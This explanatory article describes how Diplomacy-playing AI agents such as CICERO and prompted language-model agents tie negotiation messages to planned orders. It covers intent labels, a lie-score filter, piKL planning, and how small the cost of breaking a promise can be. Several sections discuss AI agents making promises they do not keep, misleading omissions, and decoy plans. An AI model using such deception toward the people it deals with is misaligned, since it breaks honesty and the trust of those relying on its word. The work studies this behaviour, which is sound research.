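# How strategic AI agents tie what they say to the moves they plan

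## Promises and orders in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a seven-player board game that Allan Calhamer created in 1954 and that was first sold in 1959. Each player commands one European power in the years before the First World War: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. After the players draw their countries, chance plays no part. Before each set of moves, they negotiate in private, and their promises are not binding. They then all submit their moves at the same time.

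This sequence poses a problem for an AI agent that does not arise in chess or Go. The agent must write messages that fit the moves it plans, then act consistently with what it has said. It must do this while six other players bargain with it and with one another, and any of them may be bluffing.

### The rules that matter for promises

The map has 75 provinces, and 34 of them are supply centres. A player may keep one unit, an army or a fleet, for each supply centre it controls. A player who reaches 18 centres, a majority, wins outright. All units have the same strength, and only one can stand in a province at a time.

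Each game year has a spring turn and a fall turn, and both open with negotiation. In person, players talk privately in twos and threes. Online, they exchange private messages, typically dozens per player in a round according to *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025). Players may say anything they like, and even a written and signed agreement has no force under the game's sixth-edition rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023). Each player then secretly writes orders, and everyone reveals them together, so nobody can see whether an ally has kept a promise before writing their own orders. A legal order stands even if the player wrote it by mistake, and a unit with an illegal order stays where it is.

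An order is an instruction to one unit, and there are four kinds. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, or support another unit, and a fleet at sea can also convoy an army across the water. In the notation players use, "A Par–Bur" means that the army in Paris moves to Burgundy, and "A Par S A Mar–Bur" means that the army in Paris supports the Marseilles army's move to Burgundy.

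Players bargain mostly over support, because a lone unit can hardly ever force another out of its province. One attacker against one defender is a standoff, which players call a bounce, and neither unit moves. With one supporter, the attacker has a strength of two and drives the defender out. The supporting unit gives up its own move for the turn, and it must be able to enter the province where the fight takes place. It can belong to a different player than the attacker. Most powers start with only three units, so support from a neighbour's fleet can decide whether an attack works. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), a study of the version played without talking, describes the game as designed so that no player can win without help from others.

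An order to support a move must also name the exact move that the other unit makes. If Bohemia supports Munich into Silesia and Munich goes to Tyrolia, the support is void, and it does not help Munich hold its ground instead. Support for a unit to stay put is likewise void if that unit tries to leave. A third player can also stop an honest promise of support from working, because an attack on the supporting unit usually cuts its support, even if the attack fails. So two allies must write matching orders without seeing each other's, and a misunderstanding can do as much harm as a betrayal.

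### England, France and the road to Holland

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced CICERO, an agent from Meta's AI laboratory, and illustrated its training with a short exchange between England and France. England offers to support France's unit in Belgium with its North Sea fleet. France declines because that unit is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support the move instead. In the paper's shorthand, which omits the letters for army and fleet, England has now promised the order NTH S BEL - HOL.

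Suppose France's unit is an army, a German army is holding in Holland without support, and nobody else interferes. France trusts England's promise and orders A Bel–Hol. The outcome depends on the orders England has written.

| England's orders | What happens on the board |
|---|---|
| F Nth S A Bel–Hol (the promise kept) | France attacks Holland with two against one. Its army moves in, and the German army must retreat or disband. |
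| F Nth S A Bel (support for Belgium in place) | The support is void, because the army in Belgium tried to move. France attacks with one against one and bounces. |
| F Nth–Hol (an attack on Holland) | England and France arrive with equal strength. Neither gets in, and the German army stays. |
| F Nth–Bel, with F Eng S F Nth–Bel (an attack on Belgium, with a second English fleet in support) | The French army bounces off Holland. England hits Belgium with two against one and drives the French army out. |

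The wrong support order in the second row is the one England offered at the start of the conversation. If England failed to update its orders after France's reply, it would submit that order in good faith. France would still be worse off than if it had rejected the idea and stayed in Belgium. Because the French army tried to move, it would get no benefit from the English fleet, and a German attack on Belgium with one supporter would dislodge it.

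The stab in the last row needs a second fleet only because Holland is occupied. If Holland were empty, the French army would move in without support, and a single English fleet could take Belgium as the army left.

England also takes a risk. If France changes its mind and leaves the army in Belgium, the North Sea fleet has used its turn to support a move that never happened. Broken promises that don't involve support can also do damage. In a worked example from Renegade Game Studios, Russia tells Germany that the Russian army will leave Prussia, then orders it to hold. The German army in Berlin therefore cannot advance to Prussia, and the German fleet that was to take its place in Berlin cannot move either.

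### Cheap talk

Economists call messages like England's cheap talk, which Farrell (1987) defined in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". He studied several firms that might enter a market with room for only one. Each firm wants to be the one that enters, but they all want to avoid entering together. Farrell showed that talking beforehand helps them coordinate some of the time, but it cannot achieve full coordination if their interests conflict even slightly.

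The effect of cheap talk depends on how far the two sides want the same thing. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, rejected both the view that people who can talk will generally reach an efficient outcome and the view that cheap talk is never credible. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT, explains that cheap-talk games always have a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages carry no information. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, no other kind of equilibrium exists. The same can hold where the sender wants the receiver to do one particular thing whatever the truth is. Messages can become informative once the two sides' preferences partly align.

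Diplomacy falls between these cases. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach et al., 2023) classes the standard game as zero-sum across all seven players, but two of them can still gain together at the expense of a third. If England wants Germany out of Holland as much as France does, England has a reason to keep its promise, and France has a reason to believe it. But if England wants Belgium, it would send France the same message, because it gains when the French army turns toward Holland. France can't tell from the wording which is true, so it has to judge from the board which interest is likely to weigh more.

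The textbook definition fits a single turn better than a whole game, which is a sequence of turns with the same partners. Once players reveal their orders, France can check whether England kept its promise, minutes after relying on it. This is too late to affect the attack on Holland, but it is before the next negotiation, when England may need something from France.

### Two ways for words and moves to part

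A commitment is a statement in a message that the sender will or will not give a certain order, such as England's promise to support the move into Holland. A message that contradicts the plan the sender held when sending it is a plan mismatch, and one that contradicts the orders the sender finally submitted is a move mismatch.

Lying about a plan and breaking a promise often occur together, as when England promises to support France while planning to take Belgium, and then takes it. But either can occur alone. Suppose England makes the same promise with the same plan, but Germany begins to threaten the English coast before the deadline. England decides that it needs France after all and orders its fleet in the North Sea to support the French army's move from Belgium to Holland (F Nth S A Bel–Hol). England has kept a promise that contradicted its plan when it was made. France gets its support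 and never learns that England had planned to take Belgium.

Suppose instead that England intends to help France take Holland when it writes to promise support. Ten minutes later it learns that Russia is heading for Norway, and it sends the North Sea fleet there. England's move doesn't match its promise, but its plan did when it made the promise. The French attack on Holland fails, just as it would have if England had been lying.

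France can detect only the move mismatch. Detecting a plan mismatch requires a record of what the sender was planning when sending the message. Some AI agents leave such a record, but human players normally do not. Neither mismatch is enough to establish deception, which also depends on what the sender was trying to make the other player believe.

### Two kinds of agent

CICERO has a planner and a dialogue model. The planner predicts the other players' orders from the board and the conversations so far, and chooses CICERO's own. The dialogue model, a language model trained further on messages from human games, writes the messages. The planner gives the dialogue model an intent, which is a set of planned orders for CICERO and for the player it is addressing. For the exchange above, the intent would be NTH S BEL - HOL for England and BEL - HOL for France, and the dialogue model would turn that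 into an English sentence. Filters then reject candidate messages that are nonsensical, strategically poor or inconsistent with the intent.

This design allows both mismatches. The dialogue model can write something that does not fit its intent, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. Meta's public announcement, *CICERO* (2022), shows one such message, in which CICERO, playing Austria, asks Italy to move to Venice and then contradicts the request. The planner also recomputes the intents every time CICERO sends or receives a message, and CICERO plays the latest version at the end of the turn. A message can therefore match the plan when it is sent but be out of date by the time CICERO submits its orders.

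CICERO nonetheless played well. Between August and October 2022 it played 40 games in an online league, where the other players did not know that one of their opponents was an AI. Its mean score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 opponents. An even split among seven players would give each about 14.3%. The games stopped at the end of the game year 1908. Unless somebody had already won outright, each player's share of the points was proportional to the square of their number of supply centres, so a player with ten centres earned four times as much as a player with five. The result applies to the whole system in fast games, with five minutes of negotiation per turn, and does not isolate the value of the messages. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) points out that the original work leaves it unclear whether CICERO owed its success to its language or to its strategic model.

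Prompted agents, which appeared from 2023 onwards, use a general-purpose language model and have no planner trained for the game. The model receives the rules, the state of the board and the conversation as text, and it writes both the messages and the orders. In the agents that Mukobi and colleagues built, each reply contains private reasoning, then the orders the model currently intends, then the messages to other players. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, made the approach work with much smaller models, down to 24 billion parameters. Their software runs rounds of messages followed by a separate request for orders, and each model keeps a private diary to carry its strategy from one phase to the next. Because no separate component in a prompted agent computes a best move to base the messages on, messages and orders match only to the extent that the model keeps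 them consistent by reading its own earlier text.

A model can also break a promise by mistake. In Duffy and colleagues' benchmark games, the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid. Their software asks the model to try again and, if that fails, makes the unit hold. If a model meant to support France into Holland but failed to write a valid order, its fleet would stay in the North Sea, and on the board this would look the same as a promise it never meant to keep.

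## Training a dialogue model to speak for a plan

CICERO's dialogue model has to write messages that fit a given set of orders. To learn this from human games, it needed examples that paired each message with the plan its writer was conveying. Human players don't record these plans, so Meta's researchers had a second model infer them for nearly 13 million messages.

### What the game records leave out

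Bakhtin and colleagues obtained the records of 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net. Players talked in 40,408 of them, exchanging 12,901,662 messages. For each turn, the records contain the players' messages to one another and the orders they submitted at the end.

Bakhtin and colleagues decided against replacing the missing plans with the orders that each message's sender and recipient submitted that turn. The sender may have been lying, or later messages may have changed the sender's plans.

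Both problems can arise in the exchange between England and France. England first offered to support Belgium in place before it knew that France was moving to Holland. If that offer were paired with the final orders, the model would learn to write about holding Belgium when the plan is to attack Holland. A lie does more harm. If England promised the support and then attacked Belgium, its promise would be paired with orders to attack, and a model trained on many such pairs would learn to promise help when it plans to attack.

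The number of lies in the webDiplomacy records is hard to estimate. *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov, 2020) collected 17,289 Diplomacy messages that their senders had marked as truthful or not. *PU-Lie* (2025) reports that about 4.5% of them are lies, and *Should I Trust You?* (2025) puts lies about moves at under 1.7% of all messages. These marks cover only 12 games and don't record which orders the sender was planning. Players on webDiplomacy may also lie more or less often than Peskov's did. But Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on the CICERO team, said in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie* that the language model "needed to overcome the density of human lying in the training data".

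### Separating what to say from how to say it

Long before CICERO, designers of goal-directed dialogue systems had one part of the program choose a symbol for the message's intended meaning and another part put it into words. Yarats and Lewis (2018), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, kept this split but had a neural network learn the symbols from human conversations. Lewis later worked on CICERO.

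In the task, two players divide a few books, hats and balls between them. Each player values the items differently and can't see the other's values. Earlier neural models for the task wrote one word at a time and used the same parameters to choose an offer and to phrase it. Training such a model to win better deals could therefore make its English worse.

Yarats and Lewis assigned each message one of 50 codes. They trained their network to learn codes that predicted the rest of the conversation and the final deal, regardless of the message's wording, so two differently worded offers of the same split could share a code. The human records contained a deal only at the end of each conversation, so for every earlier message Yarats and Lewis used a prediction of the deals the players might reach if they stopped talking at that point. CICERO defines intent in a very similar way.

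One network then chose a code, and another turned it into a sentence. When Yarats and Lewis applied reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) only to the first network, the agent got better deals and its language stayed human-like. When they applied it to all the parameters, the agent could still reach high rewards, but its language became poor. Even without reinforcement learning, the agent with codes averaged 6.75 points against a plain word-by-word model. The plain model averaged 5.33 against a copy of itself.

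The split did not make the messages consistent. In 1,000 conversations, Yarats and Lewis found 23 messages from their model that contradicted themselves, compared with 11 from a model without codes. Some versions that planned ahead also appeared to accept a deal while changing its terms. For example, an agent told "you get 2 hats" could answer "Okay deal, so I get 3 hats".

The learned codes would also have been awkward for a separate planner to use, because their meaning had to be guessed from sample messages. CICERO instead uses orders, Diplomacy's existing notation for plans, which a planner can compute and a player can read.

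### Intents and the training objective

Bakhtin and colleagues define the intent of a message as the most likely set of actions that its sender and recipient will take if they say nothing more after it arrives. The set covers the current turn and several later ones. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, call this an approximation, because they wanted to capture what a message communicates and used its effect on the two players' next moves as a proxy.

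They chose orders so that the planner could pick moves that helped both players and have the dialogue model propose them. Another reason was that the dialogue model no longer had to work out which moves were legal and sensible, so it was less likely to suggest an impossible or pointless one.

An intent usually contains far more orders than its message mentions. In one training example that Brown and colleagues built from model-written dialogue, Turkey asks Austria to support its fleet into the Ionian Sea. The intent contains that move, the matching support order for Austria's fleet in Greece, and orders for every other Turkish and Austrian unit. It lists nine orders for the current turn and more through the following spring. The dialogue model has to learn from human examples which of these orders a player would mention.

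The dialogue model has 2.7 billion parameters. Its training objective was the probability of the human player's message *y*, given the context *x* and the intent *z*. The context includes the sender's conversations with all six other players, the board, recent orders and a rating of the sender's skill. For one message, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k} \log p_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}, z)$$

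Here *y*<sub>k</sub> is the *k*-th token of the message (a word or part of a word), *y*<sub><k</sub> is everything before it, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The loss falls as the model gives a higher probability to each token the human wrote. Because *z* is included, the model learns what a person in this position might say to convey these particular orders, rather than what they might say in general.

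This objective doesn't reward honesty or winning. The model learns the connection between orders and words entirely from the labels. If the labels often failed to match the messages, *z* would not help predict the text, and the model would learn to ignore it.

Once the model has learned to use *z*, the intent controls the message, so changing the orders should change what the model says. In Meta's example, CICERO is playing France and plans for England to support it into Burgundy, so it might write, "Hi England! Are you willing to support me into Burgundy this turn?" Brown and colleagues used the skill rating in the same way. It ran from 1 to 5 in training, and they fixed it at 5 in play so that the model would imitate the better players. During play, CICERO's half of the planner's intent for the current turn is the move it means to make at that point.

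### Labelling the England–France exchange

The labels came from another model, which predicts a player's orders from the board and the conversation. Brown and colleagues first trained this model to write Diplomacy messages, then to predict the orders players submitted at the end of the turn.

If players often promise support and then attack, an accurate predictor trained on every turn learns to discount promises. That would help it guess England's next move, but the label for England's promise should be the order England promised. So Brown and colleagues trained the predictor on a "truthful" subset of the games, in which players' words appeared to match their moves.

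#### The lie score

Nobody had marked the lies in the webDiplomacy games. To find likely ones, Brown and colleagues looked at whether another player would have grounds to complain on the following turn. They gave each turn a lie score:

$$L(s_t, D_t) = \max_{i,j} \sum_{m \in M} P_{i \to j}(m \mid s_{t+1}, D_t)$$

*D*<sub>t</sub> is the dialogue in turn *t*, and *s*<sub>t+1</sub> is the state of the game at the start of the next turn, when everyone has seen the orders. *M* is a set of possible complaints, such as "you lied to me last turn". *P*<sub>i→j</sub>(*m*) is the probability that player *i* would send complaint *m* to player *j* at that point, according to a dialogue model trained without intents. The formula adds the probabilities of all the complaints for each pair of players and takes the highest total.

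The score reflects how natural a complaint would be at the start of the next turn, whether or not any player complained. If England promised to support France into Holland but then sent its North Sea fleet into Belgium, a complaint from France would be natural, so the score would be high. If England gave the support, a complaint would be out of place. Brown and colleagues dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores.

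The score detects grounds for complaint, which are not quite the same as lies. If England promised support in good faith and then had to send the fleet to Norway, France would have as much reason to complain as if England had lied. The difference hardly matters for training the predictor, because the turn is a bad example whether or not England meant its promise.

Lies that the score missed are a bigger worry. Brown and colleagues report how much the filtering improved the labels, but not what share of the dishonest turns it caught. The 5% is a share of turns, so it can't be compared directly with the 4.5% of messages marked as lies in Peskov's data, because a turn contains many messages. If a turn had 20 messages and 1.7% of messages were lies about moves, scattered at random, nearly three turns in ten would contain at least one such lie. Real lies probably cluster, which would lower that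 figure, and the rate on webDiplomacy may be different. Even so, the predictor probably trained on a fair number of dishonest turns.

#### Reading off the orders

England's first message offers to support the French unit in Belgium. The predictor receives the conversation only up to that message, so France's later refusal can't affect the label. Brown and colleagues then add an invented message from each player to the other, both reading "I've entered those orders." The conversation now looks as if both players agreed to England's offer. The predictor gives support for Belgium as England's order and a hold in Belgium as France's, and these orders become the intent of the offer.

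The team repeats the procedure for each message. By the time England agrees to support the move, the conversation includes France's plan to go to Holland, so the label becomes NTH S BEL - HOL for England and BEL - HOL for France.

The predictor uses all the messages the sender has sent or received to predict the sender's orders, but only the messages between the sender and recipient to predict the recipient's. This makes it look as though the recipient is coordinating with nobody else. If England writes to France, and France has also been making plans with Germany, the French orders in the label for England's message won't reflect those plans.

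The table compares these labels with the final orders. Its last row is an added case in which England breaks its promise.

| England's message | Final orders that turn | Label the method aims for |
|---|---|---|
| Offers to support Belgium in place | NTH S BEL - HOL; BEL - HOL | NTH S BEL; BEL H |
| Agrees to support the move to Holland, and does | NTH S BEL - HOL; BEL - HOL | NTH S BEL - HOL; BEL - HOL |
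| Agrees to support the move to Holland, then attacks Belgium | NTH - BEL; BEL - HOL | NTH S BEL - HOL; BEL - HOL |

The label in the last row contains the order that England would give if it were honest, because the predictor learned from turns that seemed truthful. This doesn't strictly fit the definition of intent, because if England is about to attack Belgium, its most likely order is the attack.

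CICERO's dialogue model trained on all the messages except 20,563 that the team set aside for validation, so its training data included plenty of lies. The 5% cut applied only to the predictor's training data. With a label like the one in the last row, a false promise of support does little damage, because the model can learn how people word such a promise from it as well as from a sincere one. When the planner later supplies a real plan to give that support, the model can use the same wording honestly.

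#### Checking the labels

To test the predictor, the researchers hand-labelled 194 messages with orders. For example, they labelled "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" with A MUN - BUR. They then counted how often the predicted orders included the labelled ones. A base version scored 77%. Starting from a model that had already learned to write Diplomacy messages raised the score to 87%, adding the invented agreement raised it to 93%, and training on the truthful subset raised it to 97%.

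The test is small, and one percentage point is about two messages, so the gain from the truthful subset is about eight messages. Brown and colleagues also added the three changes one after another, and the gain from each might have been different in another sequence. A prediction passed if it contained the orders in the message, whatever orders it gave for the other units. The 97% therefore shows that the labels nearly always included the orders in the message, but not that the players intended the other orders in the labels, which nobody could check for most messages.

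### Do the messages fit the plan?

Bakhtin and colleagues compared three versions of the dialogue model. The first took only the conversation as input, the second also took the state of the game, and the third, which CICERO used, took the intent as well. Two expert Diplomacy players judged messages from each version in 126 situations. The messages had not yet gone through CICERO's filters.

| | Conversation only | With game state | With game state and intent |
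|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the plan | 76.19% | 83.33% | 92.86% |
| Consistent with the game state | 61.90% | 84.13% | 87.30% |
| High quality | 20.64% | 29.37% | 37.30% |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 8.02 | 7.94 | 7.70 |

Intents helped most in keeping messages consistent with the plan. Of the 126 whole messages, 30 didn't fit the plan when the model had only the conversation, 21 when it also had the game state, and 9 when it had the intent as well. Adding the intent more than halved the failures, but about one unfiltered message in fourteen still didn't fit.

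The first version did surprisingly well for a model that had no access to the plan, probably because many messages don't commit the sender to anything specific and so are hard to contradict. In other situations, the best move may be obvious enough from the conversation.

With the intent added, four more messages were consistent with the game state, a small gain that could easily be chance in a sample of this size. Ten more messages were high quality, which is not conclusive either. The experts counted a message as high quality if it stood out from what an average human would write, and most messages fell short of that even with intents.

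Perplexity measures how well a model predicts human messages from games it did not train on. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Adding the intent lowered perplexity by 0.24, three times as much as adding the game state did. This shows that the model was using the intent. It is weaker evidence that the model writes better messages, because the predictor that labelled each message took that message as input, so the label contained information about the text the model was trying to predict.

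The expert ratings also have a weakness. Both annotators co-wrote the CICERO paper, and they chose the 126 situations themselves because they found them interesting. They knew that a model had written every message, but not which version, so they couldn't easily favour the one with intents. Still, interesting situations probably aren't typical, so these percentages may not hold for an ordinary turn.

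#### No evidence that intents won more games

In simulated games, removing the intents didn't lower CICERO's score. Brown and colleagues had one CICERO play against six agents that imitated human players, and it averaged 32.0%. A version without intents or message filters averaged 35.5%.

Brown and colleagues attribute this to their simulated opponents. In human games, players who exchange many friendly messages tend to treat each other well, and the imitation agents had learned that pattern regardless of the messages' content. An agent could do better against them just by writing more, and turning off the filters let more messages through. When the researchers made the full CICERO send about four times as many messages, its score rose from 32.0% to 50.4%. Games against opponents like these can't show whether writing messages that fit the plan helps an agent.

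That explanation doesn't apply to the other simulation, in which the opponents were six copies of CICERO. Sending more messages had little effect on these opponents, and the version without intents scored 14.5%, compared with the 14.3% that each of seven identical agents would average. So intents made no measurable difference in this simulation either.

Human opponents might well have punished the contradictions, but the team had run no human games with a dialogue model that lacked intents, according to a team member writing as MetaAI_Official on Reddit in December 2022. The team expected such a model to frustrate people, who would then be unlikely to cooperate with it and would quickly recognise it as an AI. That is plausible, but without such games the case for intents depends on the ratings of individual messages.

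### What an intent leaves open

During development, Bakhtin and colleagues considered richer intents that would have directed a message at particular orders within the plan, included the actions of third parties, or set the tone. They left these out because such details are harder to label in human messages and harder for the planner to choose. Each extra setting also makes it more likely that the dialogue model will be given a combination unlike anything in its training data, where its output is less reliable.

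These choices limit what the planner can control. It can give the dialogue model England's plan to support France into Holland, but it cannot specify that England should sound reassuring, ask what France is planning or explain why the attack is a good idea. If England writes that Germany is about to leave Holland undefended, no order in the intent corresponds to that claim, because the intent contains orders only for England and France. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that their intents gave CICERO little control over strategically revealing information, asking questions and explaining its actions.

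A message can also fit its intent and still leave out the part that matters most to the recipient. Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which CICERO, playing England, plans to convoy an army to Norway and move aggressively against Russia in the Barents Sea. It tells Germany about both moves. It tells Russia only that it has kept its options open, and asks whether Russia would mind an English army in Norway. The message to Russia doesn't contradict the plan, but it leaves out the fleet heading for the Barents Sea.

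Another difficulty is that the team's labeling method gave the dialogue model few examples in which the intent included an attack on the message's recipient. People seldom tell a player that they are about to attack them. If England hides an attack on Belgium behind a promise of support, the label should contain the support, not the attack. When CICERO did plan to attack the player it was writing to, Bakhtin and colleagues found that the intent was sometimes unlike those in the dialogue model's training data.

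## Choosing the plan to speak from and the move to play

CICERO's dialogue model can put almost any plan into words, so what CICERO promises depends on the plan its planner supplies. That plan may change several times in a turn.

Bakhtin and colleagues describe a turn that runs in this order:

1. The planner predicts what each of the other six players will do, using the board and CICERO's conversations.
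2. It chooses one action for CICERO. An action is a full set of orders, one for each unit.
3. It chooses an action for the player CICERO is about to write to.
4. The dialogue model turns these two actions into candidate messages. Filters reject some of them, and CICERO sends one that passes.
5. Each time CICERO sends or receives a message, the planner starts again.
6. At the deadline, CICERO submits the latest action the planner chose for it.

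### Predicting the other players' orders

The planner starts from an anchor policy, a model's estimate of how likely a human is to choose each action, given the board and the conversation. Suppose CICERO is playing England and France has just said that its army in Belgium is going to Holland. The anchor policy gives that move a high probability because people who write such a message usually make the move.

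Imitation alone makes a weak player. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) notes that models trained to copy people in chess, Go and Diplomacy play worse than the people they copy. An agent that learns only by playing against itself can have the opposite problem, because it may become strong while developing habits that human allies can't follow. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, proposed a compromise called piKL. It predicts each player's orders by assuming that the player wants a high score but also tends to act as people usually do. Player *i* is assumed to maximise

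$$U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here π<sub>i</sub> is the player's policy, which gives a probability for each action, and π<sub>−i</sub> is the other players' policies. The first term, *u*<sub>i</sub>, is the player's expected score. The second is a penalty for straying from the anchor policy τ<sub>i</sub>, scaled by the anchor strength λ. *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the player gives more probability to actions that are unlikely under the anchor policy.

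piKL finds these policies by repetition. In each round, it weights every action *a* by

$$\tau_i(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_i(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where *Q*<sub>i</sub>(*a*) is the action's expected score against the other players' current policies. It scales the weights so that they add up to one, then averages the result with those of earlier rounds.

To illustrate the effect of λ, suppose the anchor policy gives France a 90% chance of moving to Holland and a 10% chance of holding in Belgium, but France's expected score is 0.02 higher if it holds. If λ is 0.3, the chance of holding rises only to 11%. At 0.01 it rises to 45%, and at 0.001 holding becomes almost certain.

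CICERO draws λ at random for each player in each round from six values, which are spread from 0.001 to 0.3 and adjusted for how uncertain the position is. The prediction therefore allows for France either doing what people usually do after such a message or making whichever moves benefit it most.

The compromise worked well in games without conversation. Jacob and colleagues added a related kind of search to a model that imitated chess players rated 1900 to 1999. The search raised the model's accuracy in predicting such players' moves from 53.2% to 54.3%, a small gain but well beyond the margin of error. With some settings, the model with search also won more than 90% of games against the original. In Diplomacy without talking, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as imitation alone did, but played much better.

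CICERO has no separate step for deciding whether a message is a lie. If France says that it is leaving Belgium when staying would be far better for it, the expected-score term moves the prediction toward staying. Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which CICERO, as France, has proposed ending a fight with England. They compare three replies:

- England agrees to leave the English Channel if CICERO's fleet returns to the North Atlantic. The planner puts an 85% chance on England leaving, and CICERO withdraws its fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast.
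- England says that it can't trust CICERO. The planner now puts the chance of an English attack at about 90%, and CICERO attacks Edinburgh.
- England agrees to leave if CICERO moves its units out of Kiel and Holland. CICERO withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies on the coast, because emptying both provinces would leave it too exposed.

#### Who knows what

CICERO runs piKL separately for each pairing of itself with another player, using only the conversation between the two, because France can't adjust its orders to something England told only Germany. According to Meta's project page, the planner also predicts what moves the other players think CICERO will make. If CICERO has promised France support, it predicts France's moves on the assumption that France has read the promise.

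Predicting each player's actions separately misses agreements between them. For example, France and Germany may have agreed that France will move into either the Ruhr or Munich with German support, but CICERO can't read their messages to find out which. The planner therefore samples 1,000 combinations of the other players' actions and gives more weight to those whose actions tend to occur together, according to a model trained through self-play.

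A second model from the same training estimates the expected scores. It takes the board that would result from a set of orders and predicts each player's share of the final points. Neither model takes dialogue as input, because simulating conversations during self-play would have required too much computation. The score estimates therefore can't depend on whether a move breaks a promise.

### One intended action for CICERO

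The planner keeps a range of possible actions for the other players, with a probability for each, but outputs only one action for CICERO. Bakhtin and colleagues say the single action is meant to avoid inconsistency between dialogue and behaviour.

Suppose the planner instead gave CICERO a 60% chance of supporting France into Holland and a 40% chance of attacking Belgium. If CICERO based each message on one of these moves, picked at random, it might promise France support and tell Germany about the attack. One of the messages would then be false whatever CICERO did. With a single intended action, all messages written from the same run of the planner describe the same orders, which CICERO would submit if the turn ended then.

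The planner could also look for a decoy plan that would draw a useful response from France if France believed it, and give the dialogue model that plan to describe instead of the real one. Bakhtin and colleagues used the real plan because it maximises CICERO's honesty and its ability to coordinate. MetaAI_Official added on Reddit that the best players seldom lie because lying destroys the trust they have built.

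Speaking from the real plan also makes the replies more useful. If CICERO tells France that it will support France's move to Holland, and France answers that its army is staying in Belgium, CICERO learns in time that the support order would fail. It would learn less about whether its real orders would work from a reply to a decoy plan. The main risk is that an honest message can warn a player of an attack, which is one of the problems the message filters address.

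This honesty covers only the current turn. The intent's orders for later turns come from a model that imitates people, not from the planner. Bakhtin and colleagues did this to save time and because plans for later turns are so uncertain. In 1901 of a test game, Italy told CICERO, which was playing Austria, that it would need help in 1902. CICERO replied that it was happy to help, but the planner had not chosen any orders for 1902.

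### An action to propose to France

Once CICERO has its own action, the planner chooses one for the recipient. It considers only actions that are at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one, under both the planner's own prediction for the recipient and a human-imitation model that predicts which orders a person's next message would be about. Of these, it picks the action that gives CICERO the highest expected score, assuming CICERO plays its own intended action.

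Suppose that CICERO, as England, intends to support France into Holland. The table uses invented numbers and leaves out France's other units.

| Order for the French army in Belgium | Probability under the planner | Probability under the imitation model | CICERO's expected score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to Holland | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.170 | Chosen |
| Hold in Belgium | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.160 | Passes, but is worth less to CICERO |
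| Move to Picardy | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.180 | Fails under the imitation model, where the minimum is 0.06 |
| Move to the Ruhr | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.175 | Fails under the planner, where the minimum is 0.05 |

CICERO would gain most if France pulled back to Picardy, but people rarely suggest that in this position. The dialogue model would have few examples to draw on, and France would probably find the request odd. People do suggest the move to the Ruhr, but the planner rates it as unlikely. If no action passes both tests, CICERO uses the imitation model's first choice.

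The recipient's half of the intent is therefore a proposal that suits CICERO. It may differ from what CICERO most expects the recipient to do, since an action needs only a tenth of the top probability to qualify. If moving to Holland had been worth only 0.150 to CICERO, CICERO would have asked France to hold in Belgium instead, even though it thought the move to Holland more likely.

The planner first chooses CICERO's own action in response to what it predicts the other players will do, and then chooses what to propose to them. If it predicts that France will probably stay in Belgium, using a fleet to support a French move to Holland seems wasteful, so CICERO is unlikely to offer that support. France may have to suggest the move first. France's message changes the anchor policy, and when the planner runs again, the support order may be the best one.

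### How much an announced plan weighs

Suppose CICERO has now promised France the support. Sending the message makes the planner run again, and it will do so several more times before the deadline. In each run, it chooses the action *a* that maximises

$$u(a, \pi_{-i}) + 0.003\,\log \tau(a)$$

The first term is CICERO's expected score against the predicted orders of the other players. The second term uses the natural logarithm of the action's anchor probability. This term is zero if a human would be certain to choose the action, and it falls as the action becomes less likely.

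The promise affects CICERO's choice through this second term. The anchor policy takes CICERO's own messages as input. People who promise a support order usually give it, so the promise should make that order more probable and an attack on Belgium less probable.

To see how strong this effect is, suppose that after the promise the anchor policy gives the support order a probability of 0.5 and an attack on Belgium 0.01. Both numbers are invented. The second term comes to −0.0021 for the support and −0.0138 for the attack. CICERO therefore keeps its word unless the attack is worth at least 0.0117 more in expected score:

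$$0.003 \times \log\frac{0.5}{0.01} \approx 0.0117$$

This is about 8% of the average score of roughly 0.143. In the next table, the support order stays at 0.5 and the probability of the attack varies.

| Anchor probability of the attack | Extra expected score the attack needs | Share of an average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0021 | 1.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.0117 | 8% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0256 | 18% |

The top row would apply if people in England's position often promised support and attacked anyway. CICERO could then do the same with almost no penalty, because the anchor policy estimates what people do after making a promise like this one. It does not separately account for what they owe the other player, and the penalty does not depend on how badly the move would hurt France.

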